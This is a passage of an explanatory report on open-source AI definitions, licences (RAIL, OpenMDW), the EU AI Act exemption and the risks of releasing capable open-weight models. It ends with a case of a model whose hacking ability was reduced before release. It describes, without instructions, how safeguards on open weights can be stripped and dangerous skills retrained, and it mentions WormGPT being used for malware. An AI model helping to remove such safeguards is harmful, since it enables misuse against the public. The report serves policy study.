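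MOF coauthor Cailean Osborne was in the Pythia group. In an Open Source Initiative interview during the drafting (*Cailean Osborne*), he called data information "a reasonable halfway house". He noted that companies withhold data both for legal reasons and to protect a competitive advantage, and that EleutherAI had to take down a collection of books from its own training data after a lawsuit.

Other critics think the definition is too strict. Meta told heise online that there is no single valid definition of open source AI, but that it intended to keep working with the OSI. Joomla Community Magazine reported that Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, acknowledged the complaint that no major commercial release meets the definition.

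### Where the definition stands in late 2026

That complaint still holds. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes adoption of the definition as minimal. Of the 40 models in RedMonk's sample that were not closed, half had open source licences, half had restrictive ones, and none qualified as open source AI. The sample excluded OLMo and Pythia, which do come with data and code, because RedMonk considered them uncompetitive.

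RedMonk was applying a newer, non-binding scheme that the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved in Paris on 29 May. It has four tiers. The lowest, "Weights Available AI", covers models with restrictions on use. "Open Weights AI" requires an open source licence for the weights and the code that runs them. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and the training data, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no gaps in the data. Llama therefore falls into the lowest tier, whereas the MOF gives it no class.

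The G7 also closes the gap in the OSI's text by letting a developer substitute data information for the data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the G7 document over three months, points out this difference from its own definition. The ministers state that openness "is not binary", while the OSI's then executive director, Stefano Maffulli, insisted in 2025 that open source is a binary threshold. The two views are compatible if the threshold is one point on a longer scale, which is roughly how the G7's tiers work.

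At the end of November 2026, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still presented version 1.0 of the definition as the current one, although a notice for a conference talk, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), had announced recommendations to the board towards an updated version. On 21 October, the OSI held the first of a series of meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina. Participants were invited to examine the definition's impact and shape how people apply it (OSI, *Open Source AI Salon*, 2026). A later announcement, the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), describes the series as a discussion of the definition's future.

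## Release norms: use restrictions, European law and dangerous capabilities

The MOF and the OSI's definition both require licences that permit any use, even a harmful one. BigScience did not want to give that permission for BLOOM.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use, modify and share the model but forbids uses such as exploiting minors, giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must impose the same bans on the next user. Osborne notes that the related OpenRAIL licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict a model's use after release.

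Supporters of licences that restrict use argue that developers know their models' weaknesses better than users do. If a language model writes fluent falsehoods, it is a poor source of medical advice, and a licence can legally prohibit that use instead of only warning against it. Some developers might also release nothing if they had to permit every use.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, counts BLOOM as fully open. It ranks releases by how much access people get, from fully closed models, through staged releases, hosted services, programming interfaces and downloadable models, to fully open ones. White and colleagues instead call BLOOM "source-available", a software term for code that people can obtain but not use freely. The labels differ because Solaiman ranks access, while the MOF checks what people may do with a release. Solaiman also treats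 full openness as a trade-off, because the developer gives up control over misuse, whereas the MOF simply gives a more complete release a higher class.

The argument against use restrictions is mostly that they create difficulties for people who try to obey them. White and colleagues point out that users must fully understand the restrictions before agreeing to them, and a company that combines several models has to do this for each one. Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictions also get lost when developers build restricted models into applications. The next user may then break a restriction without knowing it.

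Such bans may do little to bind anyone else. If weights can't be copyrighted, as Osborne believes, a RAIL can restrict their use mainly as a contract, and someone who got a copy elsewhere may never have agreed to it. Criminals are unlikely to comply even if they are bound. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) reports that cybercriminals used WormGPT, a tool built on GPT-J, to write malware and phishing emails. White and colleagues cite GPT-J as properly open, but a list of forbidden uses would hardly have stopped the criminals.

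Use restrictions can still influence organisations with lawyers. A government agency that wants to screen asylum claims might well reject BLOOM because of its licence. The MOF gives no credit for this effect. However, the Model Openness Tool (MOT) lists components with unacceptable licences separately from unreleased ones, so readers can distinguish BLOOM from an unreleased model.

### OpenMDW: one licence for a whole release

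The Linux Foundation's own licence, OpenMDW, has no use restrictions. Mike Dolan, the foundation's head of legal programmes, explains in *For Approval* that the licence grew out of the MOF after academic researchers struggled with the framework's separate licences and asked for one that could cover everything (Dolan, 2026).

The OpenMDW licence defines "Model Materials" as one or more models, with their architecture and parameters, plus any related data, documents and software that the developer provides under the licence. Recipients may do anything with these materials free of charge, and the licence covers any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights that apply. If they redistribute any part, they must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. The licence puts no conditions on the model's outputs, so people may use them to train other models.

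The first sentence of OpenMDW says that using the materials counts as accepting the agreement. Osborne explains that the drafters added it because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. Another clause makes recipients responsible for clearing other people's rights, so a developer can release a dataset under OpenMDW without promising that it owns the rights to every text in it.

Recipients lose their rights if they sue anyone over the materials, unless the other side sued first. In version 1.0 the rule applied only to patent claims. Version 1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released on 28 May, extends it to copyright claims, and Dolan describes this as the only substantive change. A publisher that sues over an OpenMDW model trained on its books would lose its licence to use that model.

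Dolan submitted version 1.1 of OpenMDW to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. One reviewer in the *For Approval* thread objected that the termination clause reaches too far, because if a release combines an original model with someone else's inference code, a patent suit over the code would also end the licence to the model. The open-source lawyer Richard Fontana, whom Dolan quotes in a reply, warned the OSI against applying a looser standard to OpenMDW as an "AI license", because people can also use it for ordinary software.

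The MOF specification accepts only OSI-approved licences for code, and the OSI was still reviewing OpenMDW at the end of August. On a strict reading, a model released entirely under OpenMDW would get no class until the OSI approves the licence, because the model's architecture code would not qualify. Osborne's slides nevertheless list OpenMDW as compatible with the MOF for all components.

Nvidia announced on the day version 1.1 came out that it would use the licence for future models in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families. Dolan had counted 19 Nvidia models under it by mid-August. The change is not complete, since an undated table on Nvidia's website lists Isaac GR00T under the company's own licence and Apache 2.0.

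*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a census posted on the licence's website on 31 August by the user cross (2026), found 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers, 30 of them from Nvidia. The census left out third-party copies and conversions, and counted a model only if its weights were clearly under OpenMDW. This took some checking, since a model's page and its licence file can name different licences, as they have at times for OpenSeek-Small, another BAAI model.

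None of these numbers measures how complete the releases are. OpenMDW covers "whatever you publish under it", as Dolan says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, and a developer can publish only the weights. Those weights would be open, but the release would lack the architecture code and documents that Class III requires. Nvidia's table lists weights, data, training recipes and evaluations for Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3. That is much more than most developers publish, but a Class I release also needs items that the table doesn't list, such as intermediate checkpoints.

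### The European exemption

In the European Union, an open licence can reduce a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts both duties for models under a "free and open-source licence" that allows access, use, modification and distribution. To qualify, the provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

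Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

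The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify for the exemption. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use don't qualify, nor do those, such as Llama's, that require special permission once a product has a certain number of users. A licence can require attribution, but a provider that charges for access to the model loses the exemption. The guidelines appear to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety, which the MOF does not. A licence like BLOOM's would therefore have a better chance of qualifying under the guidelines than under the MOF, although its ban on all medical advice may be too broad.

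| | MOF Class III | AI Act, Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, under an open licence | Public, under a free and open-source licence |
| Architecture | Code under an OSI-approved licence | Information is enough |
| Instructions for use | Recommended content of the model card | Required |
| Evaluation results | Required | Not a condition |
| Data card | Required | Not a condition, but a separate duty to summarise training content remains |
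| Systemic risk | Makes no difference | Ends the exemption |

In most respects, the Act's exemption is easier to qualify for than an MOF class. Heron, the invented model from the worked example, loses its class when its laboratory removes the data card, but it could keep the exemption. A Class III model would normally meet the Act's publication requirements, unless it poses systemic risk or its developer charges for it. A developer seeking the exemption can therefore use the MOF class as evidence, but still needs to check the law.

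Osborne's slides state that OpenMDW meets the Act's definition of a free and open-source licence. The claim comes from the licence's own steward, but the licence's terms give little reason to doubt it. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow the same four things, so developers don't need OpenMDW to qualify.

The Commission's amending proposal of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, dealt mainly with deadlines for high-risk systems and would leave Article 53(2) unchanged. The main change in 2026 is that, under the Act's original timetable, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption therefore risks a fine.

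### Whether to release a capable model at all

The AI Act treats the most capable models differently, but the MOF grades them like any others. White and colleagues leave safety, security and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) to other methods. They do discuss the dangers of open models and cite a review that concludes the benefits outweigh the risks.

This exclusion affects grades. Suppose Heron's laboratory trained the model on a dataset that it considers too dangerous to publish. White and colleagues recommend documenting any limits on sharing sensitive data, but Class I still requires all the training data. Heron can therefore reach only Class II, as it would if the laboratory had kept the dataset secret to protect its business.

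This result is defensible because outsiders can't reproduce the model in either case. But White and colleagues also call Class I the "gold standard" and want the classes to encourage fuller releases, so the grade is more than a neutral description. Nobel and colleagues argue that the openness of a component is a matter of degree and not good in itself, and that policymakers should weigh the effects of releasing each one. The MOF similarly separates the components but always counts releasing more of them as better.

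In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models might soon be too risky to release in full, at least at first, because developers can't recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards. They proposed getting many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as staged release, access for selected researchers and outside audits.

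Sayash Kapoor and colleagues responded to this kind of concern in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They accepted that nobody can withdraw an open model or monitor its use, but argued that risk should be judged by how much more harm people could do with an open model than they already could with closed models or a search engine. They called this marginal risk. To assess it, they proposed identifying a specific threat, examining the existing risk and defences, and then determining what the model adds and how easily people could defend against it. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too weak to show how large the marginal risk was.

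Open models have since become much more capable. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. This weakens Seger's case in one way, since a developer that withholds a model may delay its misuse only until a competitor publishes a similar one. The short gap also means dangerous abilities reach the public sooner. Kapoor's test has become harder to apply because every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could add a lot of risk even if each one adds little.

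California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety controls after a model's release. According to Nobel and colleagues, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have provided those controls.

The Linux Foundation opposes such limits. In July 2026 it signed an open letter with Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urging policymakers to encourage open frontier models. The foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. It cites an attack on Hugging Face, whose defenders could not use closed models to respond and relied on open ones to analyse the attack.

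That is a real advantage, but one incident isn't enough evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. The foundation also argues that outsiders make open models safer by inspecting them, as they do with software. Outsiders can do only part of that inspection with the weights alone, which is why the foundation's framework has Classes II and I.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more weight to the dangers. It acknowledges the benefits of open-weight models for research and for people with few resources, but warns that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Better tools for defenders don't solve either problem, and many organisations that attackers target are slow to adopt them.

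### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a compromise in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. Moonshot had measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and reduced that ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this frank and unusual for a model launch.

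Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability only modestly. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Moonshot thus removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 and left the rest in the released model. It released the weights on 4 November and says the model rivals top US models on coding.

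Kapoor's method would compare the model with what attackers already had. Kimi K3 was itself open-weight, so the increase from 33% to 81% is large for anyone who relied on Moonshot's models. It would be smaller for someone with access to a strong closed model, and a test score doesn't show how many real attacks would succeed. Still, these scores are more specific evidence about added capability than Kapoor and colleagues usually had in 2024.

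Seger's worry about removable safeguards also applies, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. Filtering the training data early enough can make this difficult. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training began, and their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Maier says K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mostly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably filtered only the later training data, and the protection may be weaker.

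Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to qualify for an MOF class because of its licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a licence named after the model. If that licence covers the architecture code and the OSI has not approved it, the model cannot qualify even for Class III, however generous the terms.

Filtering out hazardous data before training would not lower the grade, because the MOF's data requirement covers only the data that developers trained on. A developer can still reach Class I after filtering, but not if it trains on hazardous data and then withholds that data.

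Removing a dangerous ability late in training can conflict with Class I, which also requires checkpoints from key intermediate stages. If the version that scored 90.5% came from such a stage, Moonshot would have to publish it to get the top grade, and anyone could then download the model it had decided not to release.
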